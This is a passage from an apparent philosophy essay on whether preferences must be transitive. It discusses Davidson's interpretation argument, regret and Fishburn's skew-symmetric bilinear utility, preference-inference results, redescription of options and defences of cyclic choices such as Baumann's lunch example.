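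Tversky thought that people often compare options attribute by attribute, since it is easier to judge the difference in intelligence between two job candidates than to combine each one's intelligence and emotional stability into an overall score. He also thought that the way options are presented affects how people compare them. For example, voters are more likely to form an overall opinion of each candidate when each gives a separate speech on all the issues, and more likely to compare candidates point by point when the campaign takes up one issue at a time. If he was right, whether a person has a separate value for each option may depend partly on how the options are presented.

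### Regret

Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden and the decision theorist David Bell developed, makes the same kind of comparison between possible outcomes. Suppose that what an agent gets from each of two options depends on which of several states of the world turns out to be the actual one. For each state, the agent compares what it would get from x with what it would have got from y, and weights the comparison by the probability of that state:

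f(x, y) = p₁·f(x₁, y₁) + p₂·f(x₂, y₂) + …

Here x₁ is what x gives in state 1, and so on. Regret may make winning $7,000 feel worse if the other option would have paid $10,000.

Fishburn gives an example with four equally likely states.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| B | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
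| C | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| D | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

A pays $1,000 more than B in three of the states and $3,000 less in the other. B compares with C in the same way, C with D, and D with A. If a $3,000 difference matters more than three times as much to someone as a $1,000 difference, that person prefers B to A, C to B, D to C, and A to D. If it matters less than three times as much, all four preferences reverse. Either way, the preferences form a cycle. An agent that maximises expected utility would be indifferent between A, B, C and D, because each offers the same four prizes with the same chances.

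This theory keeps most of the standard one. The statistician L. J. Savage had shown how to derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among options of this kind, using axioms that include one requiring the preferences to be complete and transitive. According to *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989), the regret formula follows from Savage's axioms if one weakens that axiom and adds his principle of conditional dominance as a separate axiom. Fishburn describes the weaker axiom as asymmetry, which requires only that an agent that prefers x to y does not also prefer y to x. The theory retains Savage's idea that states in which both options give the same result should not affect the choice, because f(z, z) is always zero and such states drop out of the sum.

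Probabilities survive too. Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, extend the approach to options that give a lottery in each state, and the agent still has ordinary probabilities for the states. This bears on the method of Ramsey's that impressed Davidson. For the man who was indifferent between the two bets on rain, to which he gave probability p, the regret formula gives

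p·f($1,000, kick) + (1 − p)·f(kick, $1,000) = 0.

Skew-symmetry turns this into (2p − 1)·f($1,000, kick) = 0, and since he prefers the money to the kick, p must be 1/2. An observer can therefore use Ramsey's test to find an event that someone thinks is 50% likely without assuming that his preferences are transitive. The observer still has to assume quite a lot about him, including that he weights outcomes by their probabilities.

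### Fishburn's utility for lotteries

Fishburn also developed a theory for lotteries with known chances. To compare lotteries p and q, imagine drawing a prize from each independently and taking the average value of f over all the pairs of prizes that could come up:

f(p, q) = Σₓ Σᵧ p(x)·q(y)·f(x, y).

This function is *bilinear*, meaning that when you replace either lottery with a mixture of two others, the value of f is the corresponding weighted average of its values for those two. The theory is therefore called skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, and *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* credits Fishburn with the 1982 theorem that establishes when preferences have this form. If f(x, y) is u(x) − u(y), the formula reduces to the difference between the two lotteries' expected utilities, so the standard theory is a special case.

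In giving up transitivity, the theory also gives up *independence*, the principle that if an agent prefers p to q, it should still do so after someone replaces the same share of each with some third lottery. Mr. S. prefers job a to job b. Offer him instead an even chance of a or c, or an even chance of b or c. There are four equally likely pairs of outcomes:

- a against b, worth 0.5
- a against c, worth −1
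- c against b, worth −0.5
- c against c, worth 0

The average is −0.25, so he now prefers the lottery with b. This assumes the two draws are independent. If one coin toss decided both lotteries, so that tails gave him c whichever he chose, the regret formula would apply. The only possible pairings would then be a against b and c against c, which average 0.25, so he would prefer the lottery with a.

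The theory keeps enough structure to make f measurable. If an agent prefers p to q and p to r, for example, then it prefers p to every mixture of q and r. Choices between lotteries also reveal how strong preferences are relative to each other, much as they did for Davidson's congressman. Offer Mr. S. either job c for certain or a lottery between a and b. He prefers c to a and b to c, so the lottery contains one job he likes less than c and another he likes more. If the chance of a is λ, he is indifferent when

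λ·f(c, a) = (1 − λ)·f(b, c).

With the numbers above, this happens when λ is 1/3. An experimenter who did not know the numbers could look for that point by varying λ, and would learn that f(c, a) is twice f(b, c). Fishburn's theory fixes f except for the choice of unit. So it makes sense to say that one of Mr. S.'s preferences is twice as strong as another, even though none of the three jobs has a utility.

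### A lottery that Mr. S. would accept

Davidson and colleagues held that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the three jobs. But suppose the department head also offers him a lottery with a 1/4 chance of a, a 1/2 chance of b and a 1/4 chance of c. Using Fishburn's formula, it compares with the three jobs as follows:

- Against a: ½ × (−0.5) + ¼ × 1 = 0
- Against b: ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × (−0.5) = 0
- Against c: ¼ × (−1) + ½ × 0.5 = 0

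He is indifferent between the lottery and each of the jobs, and therefore between this lottery and any other lottery over the jobs. Since he prefers nothing to this lottery, he can choose it rationally by Davidson and colleagues' own definition.

There is always at least one lottery like this when the number of options is finite. Imagine a game in which two players each name a job, and the player who names y pays f(x, y) to the player who names x. If f(x, y) is negative, the player who names x pays instead. The rules are the same for both players, so neither has an advantage. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a randomised strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the other does. The probabilities in that strategy are the chances in the lottery. For a cycle of three options, the chance of each is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. Job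 b has the largest chance, one half, because Mr. S.'s preference between a and c is the strongest.

This solution requires knowing how strong his preferences are, not just their directions. If a $1,000 gap were worth 4 to him instead of 3, the cycle would be the same but the right chances would be 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The solution also assumes that he feels about lotteries the way Fishburn's theory says he does, which his three answers about jobs don't establish. And it works only until the draw, after which Mr. S. has one of the jobs, prefers another, and is as open to the department head's offers as before.

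### What is left of the ranking

A cycle among some options need not prevent an agent from ranking the others. Suppose the department head adds two more jobs: d, a deanship at $9,000, and e, an unpaid lectureship. If Mr. S. prefers d to every other job and every other job to e, then d ranks at the top and e at the bottom, even though his preferences among a, b and c are still cyclic.

Something similar holds whenever an agent has a strict preference between every two options. Two options belong to the same block if a chain of preferences leads from each to the other. Every cycle then lies within a single block, and the blocks can be ranked. If the agent prefers x to y and the two are in different blocks, it must prefer everything in x's block to everything in y's block. Otherwise it would prefer some y′ in y's block to some x′ in x's block, and a chain would lead from x to y, then to y′,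 x′ and back to x, which would put x and y in the same block. Three or more blocks cannot form a cycle, for the same reason.

One can therefore give each block a score, say 3 for d, 2 for a, b and c, and 1 for e, but the equal scores do not mean that Mr. S. is indifferent between the three middle jobs. The scores are less useful when the blocks are larger. The original three jobs form a single block, so there is nothing to rank. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of preference among five options, 544 put all five in the same block. A single wrong answer can also eliminate the ranking. If Mr. S. misread a question and said that he preferred the lectureship to the deanship, all five jobs would form one block.

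Indifference also weakens the result. If an agent prefers x to y but is indifferent between z and each of them, all three are in separate blocks, and the agent's preferences don't determine where z's block belongs.

### Which uses of "utility" need transitivity?

When options within a block form a cycle, none of them is best. Aleskerov and colleagues note that every finite set of options contains one to which the agent prefers no other exactly when the agent's preferences have no cycles. Mr. S. has a best job when the deanship is available, but not when he has to choose from a, b and c.

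When preferences are cyclic, an option also has no value by itself. If we try to assign one by picking a job as a benchmark and measuring the others against it, the ranking for Mr. S. depends on which job we pick.

| Benchmark | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | c, a, b |
| b | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | a, b, c |
| c | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | b, c, a |

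Each row looks like a perfectly good utility function, and someone who used only one benchmark would never find out about the cycle.

Averaging over the benchmarks gives −1/6 for a, 0 for b and 1/6 for c. To interpret these averages, Huang and colleagues use a theorem that any skew-symmetric function is the sum of a difference between scores and a purely cyclic part, which averages to zero for every option. Mr. S.'s scores are the averages above, and his cyclic part is 2/3 for a over b, for b over c and for c over a. The cyclic part is much larger than the score differences, so ranking the jobs by score alone (c, b, a) gets two of his three preferences wrong. The scores also depend on which options are in the set. If the department head advertised a second job identical to a, then a and b would tie and c's lead over b would triple, even though Mr. S. felt the same about every job as before.

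If options don't have separate values, the gains from moving between them can't be added up consistently. Mr. S. gains 0.5 by moving from c to b and another 0.5 by moving from b to a, but he loses 1 if he moves from c to a directly. Totalling the benefits of several changes, or saying how much better off a person is than last year, requires both routes to give the same total, which they don't when preferences are cyclic.

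Utility therefore needs transitivity if it is a number that an option has by itself, but not if it measures how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. The second kind is enough for some decisions. Wright, the congressman, could use it to decide whether to accept the weakened bill or press for the full one, with a one-in-three chance of success. If f(full, weakened) is 1 and f(defeat, weakened) is −1, then the value of pressing for the full bill, relative to accepting the weakened one, is ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × (−1) = −⅓, so he should compromise, as he should on the original calculation. This calculation doesn't use his preference between the full bill and defeat, so his preferences among the three outcomes could be cyclic without affecting the answer. A cycle could matter if he had a third course of action.

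## Does Davidson's argument succeed?

In 1976, Davidson asked what a number could measure if "longer than" were not transitive, and he allowed that someone might find or invent an answer. Fishburn's numbers for pairs of options are an answer, and Tversky had already published one for preferences in 1969. If Davidson claimed that nobody can measure preferences unless they are transitive, he was wrong.

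Davidson could reply that whatever f measures isn't preference, so Fishburn has changed the subject. But in "Mental Events" he wrote that no clear line separates changing the subject from saying something new about the old one, and here most things stay the same. For example, Ramsey's test still works. It would be strange to say that Mr. S. prefers a deanship to an unpaid lectureship, but does something other than prefer when he picks the full professorship over the associate one.

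Fishburn's theory is also a tight set of conditions, of the kind Davidson thought all measurement depends on. Pointing this out is a better reply, but it shows only that measurement needs some such theory, and Fishburn's does without transitivity. The case for transitivity then has to come from the other half of Davidson's argument, about what it takes to interpret a person.

### Does one cycle spoil the rest?

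Someone comparing ten job offers might have preferences that form a cycle among three offers in the middle of the list but are otherwise consistent. A single ranking would fit 44 of the 45 pairwise comparisons, and only one of the 120 sets of three offers would form a cycle. This person looks largely coherent, which is all that Davidson's holism about attitudes requires.

Length is different, because there one failure of transitivity would leave no object with a consistent rank. Davidson calls this easy to show but doesn't give the proof, which probably goes something like this. Suppose rod a is longer than b, b is longer than c, and c is longer than a. Take any object x that is longer than a, and find a piece y that makes up the difference, so that a and y laid end to end are exactly as long as x. Adding the same piece to two rods doesn't change which is longer. So a + y is longer than b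 + y, which is longer than c + y, which is longer than a + y. Since a + y is as long as x, x is in a cycle too. (If x is shorter than a, lay enough copies of x end to end and run the same argument on the whole row.)

You can't measure job offers by laying them end to end, but lotteries can play a similar role, and this may be the best defence Davidson has. Suppose Mr. S. obeys independence, so that swapping one prize in a lottery for a prize he likes less always makes the lottery worse. Suppose also that the deanship is worth exactly as much to him as some lottery between job a and a job z that he prefers to the deanship. If we swap a for b in that lottery, then b for c, then c for a, he likes the lottery less after every swap, yet he ends with the one he started with. Since the deanship is worth the same to him as that lottery, it is also part of a cycle, even though it seemed to rank above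 the original one.

If an agent keeps all the other axioms of the standard theory, a single cycle spreads. But he need not keep them. In Fishburn's theory, independence fails along with transitivity, and the cycle need not spread to the deanship. Someone who is only comparing ten job offers may also have no settled preferences about lotteries.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, raise a related problem. Davidson came to rely on Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which derives an agent's beliefs and desires from preferences that satisfy certain axioms. If having beliefs and desires requires satisfying a set of axioms, then demanding axioms will produce "false negatives", people with ordinary human failings who are wrongly classed as lacking beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make this objection to theories with stronger axioms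 than Jeffrey's, but it also applies to transitivity. Davidson would answer that preferences only have to be largely transitive, but a theorem about transitive preferences doesn't establish anything about largely transitive ones. If he insists on exact transitivity, he rules out too many people, and if he relaxes it, he has to count Mr. S. as having beliefs and desires.

### Is transitivity one of the basic principles?

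In "Incoherence and Irrationality", Davidson describes a man choosing among three houses to rent, whose cycle is like Mr. S.'s but with space in place of rank. He prefers a large house at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, and the medium one to a small one at $600, but he prefers the small one to the large one. Davidson objects, as he did in 1955, that whichever house the tenant chooses, he prefers another. The tenant replies that he would take the large house if all three were available, and that he prefers the small one to the large one only when no other house is on offer. Davidson admits that he might have trouble explaining what is irrational about that.

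Davidson answers that the tenant already accepts the principles of decision theory, whether he knows it or not. But the dispute is about whether transitivity is one of the principles that every thinker must follow. The tenant's other attitudes are coherent. He wants space, he wants to save money, and he can say which of these mattered more in each comparison. An interpreter who attributes cyclic preferences to him can predict what he will do when offered any two of the houses, or all three.

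Davidson also says that there is no definite list of basic principles. He thinks nobody can settle in advance which departures from rationality we will be able to understand, because that depends on the background against which we see them. He tells readers not to worry about whether his own examples draw the line in the right place. The background to the tenant's cycle is about as favorable as it could be, so by this standard we should be able to understand the cycle.

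The philosopher Adrian Piper's defence is closer to Davidson's original doubt. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper says that if transitivity is something like a conceptual truth about preferring, then a person who violates it has no genuine preferences among the three options. People can still choose in cycles, just as they can contradict themselves out loud. Piper doesn't think transitivity is a law of logic as it stands, and says someone needs to spell out the conditions under which it holds.

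I doubt that the comparison with speech helps much here. A person who says "it's raining and it isn't" leaves us with no idea whether he will take an umbrella, whereas we can tell what the tenant will choose. If he had no preference between the large house and the medium one, we would expect him not to care which he got, yet he takes the large one and explains why. We could say that he lacks only one of the three preferences, but we couldn't tell which from anything he says or does. Someone who preferred each of two houses to the other would be much closer to a contradiction, but we can derive such preferences from the tenant's cycle only by assuming transitivity.

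### What if "prefers" just means "picks"?

Davidson conceded that transitivity becomes an empirical claim once someone gives "prefers" a fixed behavioural test, and he had once worked that way himself. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, describes how Davidson, Suppes and Sidney Siegel, in their 1957 book on decision making, treated transitivity as a simplification that an experimenter could test by watching what people decide. If the predictions failed, the theorist had to revise the formal model, its empirical interpretation, or both.

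Lee compares this to the frictionless plane that physicists use to study motion. The sociologist Max Weber recommended explaining a stock exchange panic in a similar way, by first working out what investors would have done if they had stayed calm and then using their emotions to explain the difference. An experimenter can likewise start by assuming transitivity without thinking that it is part of the concept of preference. Lee argues that Davidson, too, could have treated the early inconsistencies in his experiment with Carlsmith as places where a simplified model didn't apply.

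Even with a fixed test, an experimenter can miss what he is looking for. Davidson and Suppes counted choosing an option as weakly preferring it, and counted a person as indifferent between two options if he weakly preferred each to the other. As Lee points out, they would therefore count someone who chose A over B and later B over A as indifferent. Kahneman and Tversky did not use this definition, so they could describe the same choices as a reversal of preference.

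Whether a behavioural test is enough depends on why someone wants to know about preferences. A supermarket that wants to predict which of two soups will sell can define "prefers" as "buys more often" and ignore what its customers have in mind. A cycle in the sales figures would then show only a pattern in what customers buy. A doctor who wants to know which treatment a patient would rather have needs to know more than what the patient chose. If the patient misread the form, the box he ticked is poor evidence of what he wants, and the doctor has to find out what he understood and what he was afraid of. Davidson's argument is about the doctor's problem and gives the supermarket no reason to expect transitive sales.

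Suppes thinks Davidson makes even the doctor's kind of problem look harder than it is. He quotes another passage of Davidson's, from "Thought and Talk", about a man choosing between an apple and a pear. A man who takes the apple may be choosing what is on his left, what is red, what he saw first, or what he thinks is more expensive. Repeating the choice helps, but the experimenter still has to work out what the man would count as the same choice. Davidson concluded that a theory of how people choose must come with a theory of what their words mean.

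Suppes treats this as an ordinary problem of experimental design. To rule out other causes of a choice, an experimenter can put the apple on the right, use a green one, or show the pear first. A physicist who wants to know what force is moving the particles in a cloud chamber also has to rule out other causes, and nobody insists on a theory of the physicist's own actions before accepting the result. Animals can't explain their choices, yet researchers have learned a lot about which foods and sugar solutions they prefer. Suppes doubts that people's explanations would add much, since people often can't say why they made even their most important decisions.

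He also describes a hidden mental state that psychologists can study without interpreting anybody's speech. In a simple model of how children learn a concept, a child who hasn't grasped it yet has the same chance c of grasping it after each trial. Until then the child answers correctly with probability p, and afterwards always. The chance of a correct answer on trial n is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹.

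The model predicts the pattern of the child's errors, including when the last one is likely to come. Researchers can check these predictions against the child's answers, even though nobody can observe the moment when the child understands.

As Davidson could point out, all these designs assume something about what the subject notices and what he counts as the same option, and Suppes grants that no science makes all its assumptions explicit. But an experimenter can check such assumptions about apples and pears without assuming transitivity. Suppose the man takes the apple over the pear wherever the apple is and whatever its colour and, after the same checks, takes the pear over a plum and the plum over the apple. His choices still form a cycle after the experimenter has dealt with the obvious rival interpretations.

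Anyone determined to save transitivity can always say that the man's tastes changed between questions. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that this kind of charity makes the transitivity requirement vacuous. Davidson comes close to agreeing, since he thought the axioms of decision theory add little empirical content to an explanation of what someone did. In his example, President Ford compromises on an energy bill to win over voters, and we learn a lot about Ford from that explanation but almost nothing about people in general.

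This position is consistent, but if no choices could count against transitivity, then none could count in its favour. It would no longer be a discovery that Carlsmith's subjects were consistent, and an experimenter could not cite transitivity as evidence that a particular person's cycle was a slip.

### An observer has to assume something

Davidson is more convincing when he says that nobody can work out what people want without assuming something about how rational they are. He became interested in the subject when he read about an experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, who offered people bets and calculated how much they valued various sums of money, assuming that they knew the odds. Other experimenters had used the same sort of bets to calculate how likely people thought various events were, assuming that people valued money in proportion to its amount. An experimenter could therefore interpret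 the same choices as evidence that people valued money in an unusual way or that they misjudged the odds, depending on what the experimenter assumed.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent's goals with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A *planner* turns these goals into behaviour, and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. They ask whether an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation can work out its goals.

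The answer is no, because any reward function fits the behaviour if you pair it with a suitable planner. At the extreme, the planner might produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function was. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help, since the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

One might hope to rule out silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner together. Some of the shortest descriptions turn out to be useless:

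- The agent has no goals and just behaves in this way.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does in each situation, and always succeeds.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and always fails.

A sensible account of a person's goals and biases is longer than these, because human biases are complicated. It also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which all the goals and the planner are reversed. For example, a chess player who wants to win and plays well behaves just like one who wants to lose and is terrible at losing. This part of the argument holds only for reasonable programming languages, because a program's length depends on the language, and nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which can't come from behaviour alone. They think people must share such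 assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

This supports Davidson's view that interpreting someone requires assumptions about rationality, but it doesn't show that transitivity must be one of them. Reward functions are numerical, so an agent that maximises one ranks its courses of action transitively. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only transitive goals, and the observer still can't tell which of them the agent has.

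Mr. S.'s three choices fit four accounts of his preferences. He might rank the jobs a, b, c and make a mistake when he compares a with c. He might rank them b, c, a and make a mistake on a and b, or rank them c, a, b and make a mistake on b and c. Or he might have cyclic preferences and make no mistakes. To decide between these accounts, we might assume that people make fewer mistakes when they have time to think. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but it is not an assumption about transitivity. If Mr. S. gives the same answers after a week's thought, that is evidence that his preferences are cyclic.

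Even if an agent's preferences were perfectly coherent, an observer could not learn everything from them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson show that in Jeffrey's theory an agent's preferences can satisfy every axiom and still not determine which of two things she thinks more likely. In a made-up example, Karla would be pleased to hear that it will snow in London this winter, and slightly pleased to hear the same about Copenhagen. News from which she learns nothing has a desirability of zero.

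| | London: probability | London: desirability | Copenhagen: probability | Copenhagen: desirability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First interpretation | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Second interpretation | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

To get the second interpretation from the first, take each thing she might hear, call its desirability d, multiply its probability by 1 + d/2, and divide its desirability by the same amount. As long as every d is above −2, this never changes which of two things she would rather hear, so both interpretations fit all her preferences. But on the first she thinks snow is more likely in Copenhagen, and on the second she thinks it is more likely in London. (The problem goes away if there is no limit to how good or bad things can get for her, but this is a lot to assume about anyone.)

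According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, Davidson compared this kind of looseness to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison seems to understate the problem. Both temperature scales always rank two days the same way by heat, but these interpretations differ on which city is more likely to get snow. An observer needs evidence or assumptions beyond Karla's preferences to choose between them.

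### Mountains, animals, firms and language models

Coherence is at most one of the things that preferring requires, since mountains also satisfy the basic axioms. If "prefers" meant "is higher than", a range of mountains would have complete and transitive preferences, and their heights in metres would be a utility function. But mountains don't prefer anything, and the order of their heights doesn't combine with beliefs to make them act, the way a person's preferences do.

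Davidson agreed, and he added strict conditions. According to Suppes's summary of "Thought and Talk", a creature that has beliefs must have the concept of belief and know what it is for a belief to be wrong, which requires understanding language. Preferences depend on beliefs, so on this view a dog has neither beliefs nor preferences.

Suppes replies that most people think a dog waiting at the door expects its owner, and that it would take a detailed theory, which Davidson doesn't offer, to show that they are wrong. Small children are an even harder case for Davidson. A child learning to crawl soon seems to have beliefs about what it can and can't manage, long before it says single words at around 22 months. It is hard to imagine a child that young having a concept of truth. If Suppes is right, a monkey that consistently chose between three foods in a cycle would be showing us something about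 its preferences. Davidson's argument implies that the monkey has no preferences, whether its choices are cyclic or transitive.

Firms have language and can act on decisions, but they may reach those decisions by voting. Suppose one director ranks three factory sites A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. We might say that the firm has cyclic preferences about the sites, or that only its directors have settled preferences about them. Either way, it would be odd to deny that the firm prefers a profit to a loss.

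Davidson also wrote essays about computers, which the philosopher Marcia Cavell summarises in her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality*. Alan Turing had proposed that a computer thinks if an interviewer can't tell its answers from a person's. Davidson objected that good answers show only that the machine puts its words together correctly. To find out whether it means anything by them, he argued, an interpreter has to see what in the world causes it to use them. The machine also needs a history of dealing with people and things for its words to mean anything.

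These conditions matter more for language models than transitivity does. A model that answered every question about pairs of jobs by looking up their salaries in a table would never produce a cycle, but we would learn only about the table from its answers. A model with an occasional cycle might or might not have the kind of history Davidson had in mind. He didn't say how much contact with the world would be enough, or whether contact through text would count.

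### What survives

Much of Davidson's argument still holds. To say what someone prefers, an observer has to know what the person thinks he is choosing and roughly why, which is possible only if most of the person's beliefs, wants and choices make sense together. Someone who compared ten options by tossing a fair coin for each pair would produce, on average, 30 cycles among the 120 sets of three, and we would learn nothing from his answers about what he wanted. The person with ten job offers had only one cycle, so we could still understand him well enough.

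Counting cycles is probably the wrong way to decide whether someone makes enough sense, though, since a person who follows a simple rule about rank and pay could produce many cycles and still be easy to understand. It is sensible to assume transitivity at first, and an observer who finds a cycle should check for misunderstandings and changes of mind before accepting it. But if the cycle remains and the person can explain each of his choices, nothing in Davidson's argument prevents us from saying that his preferences are cyclic.

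## Is a cycle a mistake, or can it be explained away or defended?

A person's preferences can be cyclic and still be a mistake. They can also seem cyclic when they aren't, because an observer has counted two different options as one. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes an example of this from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps the other after the guest chooses. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one.

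The guest's preferences form a cycle if the options are just pieces of fruit. But he isn't confused. To him, taking the big apple when the host gets an orange is a different option from taking it when the host gets the small apple, because only the second is rude.

### Turning one option into two

Splitting an option like this to remove a cycle is called redescription. Davidson and colleagues used it in 1955 to deal with changes of mind. If Mr. S. later values job a differently, they would count the earlier a and the later a as two alternatives. If he prefers the earlier a to b, b to c, and c to the later a, he has then ranked four alternatives without a cycle. They thought the same method could handle many other apparent counterexamples to transitivity.

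Every cycle can be explained away by labelling each option with the alternative it was compared against, so that "a when the alternative was b" is a different option from "a when the alternative was c". Three jobs then become six labelled options, each of which appears in exactly one comparison. A utility function that assigns 1 to the option the agent picked in each pair and 0 to the other fits every answer. The same method works for ten jobs, which give 90 labelled options and 45 comparisons, even if the agent tossed a coin each time.

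But as Baumann (2022) points out in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, the labels also break the links between preferences that were already transitive, such as preferring a to b, b to c, and a to c. Transitivity only applies when the same option appears in more than one comparison, and once the options are labeled, none does.

Tversky had the same worry about experimenters who describe outcomes however they like. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) quotes his 1975 warning that "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". An empty theory can't predict what people will choose or show that they have chosen badly.

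Piper makes the same charge about changes of mind, and adds in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that treating preferences as lasting dispositions doesn't help, because someone who changes his mind after every choice has only a series of momentary rankings, each consistent. That seems too pessimistic, because if Mr. S. "changes his mind" in the same way every time he goes through the three pairs, the simplest description is that he has a lasting disposition to choose in a cycle.

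### Which differences count?

The philosopher John Broome tried to say when splitting an option is legitimate. His example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because he would feel like a coward if he stayed behind. There is nothing cowardly about missing Rome. Maurice can therefore say that he has a ranking of four options:

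1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

Broome answered in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice might be a good enough reason, but the bare fact that the other option was Rome isn't. He also suggested getting the same result by letting people split options however they like but requiring them to be indifferent between the two versions unless they have a good reason not to be. If Maurice has to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, his four preferences no longer form a ranking, and the cycle returns.

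Either way, somebody has to judge which preferences are reasonable. Broome thought this was a problem for followers of Hume, because Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome considers people who agree with Hume about single preferences but think that some patterns of preference are irrational. According to Mamou, Broome argued that this position fails. A ban on cycles doesn't rule out any pattern of choices unless some single preferences also count as irrational, such as a preference between two equally good ways of staying at home. This is also a problem for Davidson, who held that an attitude is never irrational on its own.

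The philosopher James Dreier wanted to avoid such judgments by asking Maurice whether he chooses mountaineering because he cares about what he would be turning down. Maurice is rational if he does, but not if he hadn't noticed that his preferences were cyclic, or had noticed but didn't care about the difference. Dreier's test is whether Maurice prefers home, having turned down Rome, to mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, because the first option exists only when the alternative is Rome, but he can still say which he prefers.

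Mamou objects that this test looks for the explanation in only one option. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but she goes mountaineering because she loves skiing. Her preferences cycle because she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She may well fail Dreier's test, though her excuse is as good as Maurice's. The obvious repair is to ask about every option that appears in two comparisons. Mamou thinks this is too demanding. It would be for a long list of options, but a cycle of three takes only three questions.

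Baccelli and Mongin would also rather ask people than rely on Broome's principle, at least where asking is practical. Their more general complaint is that people who redescribe options tend to stop as soon as the paradox goes away. Their main example is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered balls, and the prizes are in millions of francs.

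| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice: safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice: risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice: safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice: risky | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose the safer bet in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. But the two choices differ only in what balls 12–100 pay, and in each choice both bets pay the same on those balls. The usual defence, as in Tversky's $400 example, is that winning nothing after turning down a sure thing is "nothing, with regret".

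If regret matters, though, we have to include it in every outcome. Someone who plays safe and sees ball 5 come up will regret missing 500. When Baccelli and Mongin include all the regrets, the regrets are the same in both choices, so a person who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will play safe both times or take the risk both times. Regret therefore doesn't explain Allais's choices, even though it seemed plausible for one cell of the table. Disappointment, in which people compare a result with what the same bet might have paid, can explain them, but that explanation violates the principle the redescription was meant to save.

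The polite guest's story is more convincing if it also fits his choices in other situations. If he is just being polite, he should take the big apple when the host isn't eating. We can test Maurice's story in a similar way, as Johan Gustafsson suggests in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by asking how he ranks staying at home without being a coward. He might have that option after climbing enough mountains to prove himself. If his preferences still form a cycle then, fear of being a coward doesn't explain it.

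### Is Fred's cycle reasonable?

Baumann accepts that some cycles are real and argues that they can be rational, meaning only that they are not irrational. In his example, Fred is choosing lunch. Fred prefers a $4 plate of spaghetti to a $2 slice of pizza, because the spaghetti is much better and $2 hardly counts. He prefers a $6 saltimbocca to the spaghetti for the same reasons. But he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca, because a $4 difference does count.

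In Baumann's example, each step up gains Fred 0.3 in taste and costs him 0.001 in money, for a net gain of 0.299. Going from the saltimbocca back to the pizza loses him 0.6 in taste but gains him 0.799 in money, for a net gain of 0.199. The same $4 counts for about four hundred times as much when taken at once as when split into two small price differences, which together cost him only 0.002.

This is the additive difference model that produced Mr. S.'s cycle, and Baumann argues that the result is reasonable. He says there is nothing wrong with caring about two things, or with caring more than twice as much about $4 as about $2. Telling Fred that his preferences are wrong because they aren't transitive would assume what the critic has to prove. Baumann also thinks that Fred can't do any better, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't.

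That last argument would excuse too much. Baumann's other character, Kurt, prefers bananas to apples, apples to peaches and peaches to bananas, and cares only about taste. Baumann calls Kurt irrational, but Kurt may be no more able to change his tastes than Fred is. We can explain how Fred's cycle, unlike Kurt's, arises from reasons we understand, so the defence depends on how good those reasons are.

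Fred's case is weak because it's unclear why $4 would matter so much to him when $2 and another $2 don't. Needing the money for something else, such as a bus ticket home, wouldn't explain it. If he could afford the ticket after buying the pizza but not after buying the saltimbocca, then either the step from pizza to spaghetti or the step from spaghetti to saltimbocca would leave him unable to afford it, so a $2 difference would matter a lot at that step. The same is true of anything else the money might buy, because each price would then have a fixed value to Fred, and fixed values can't produce his cycle.

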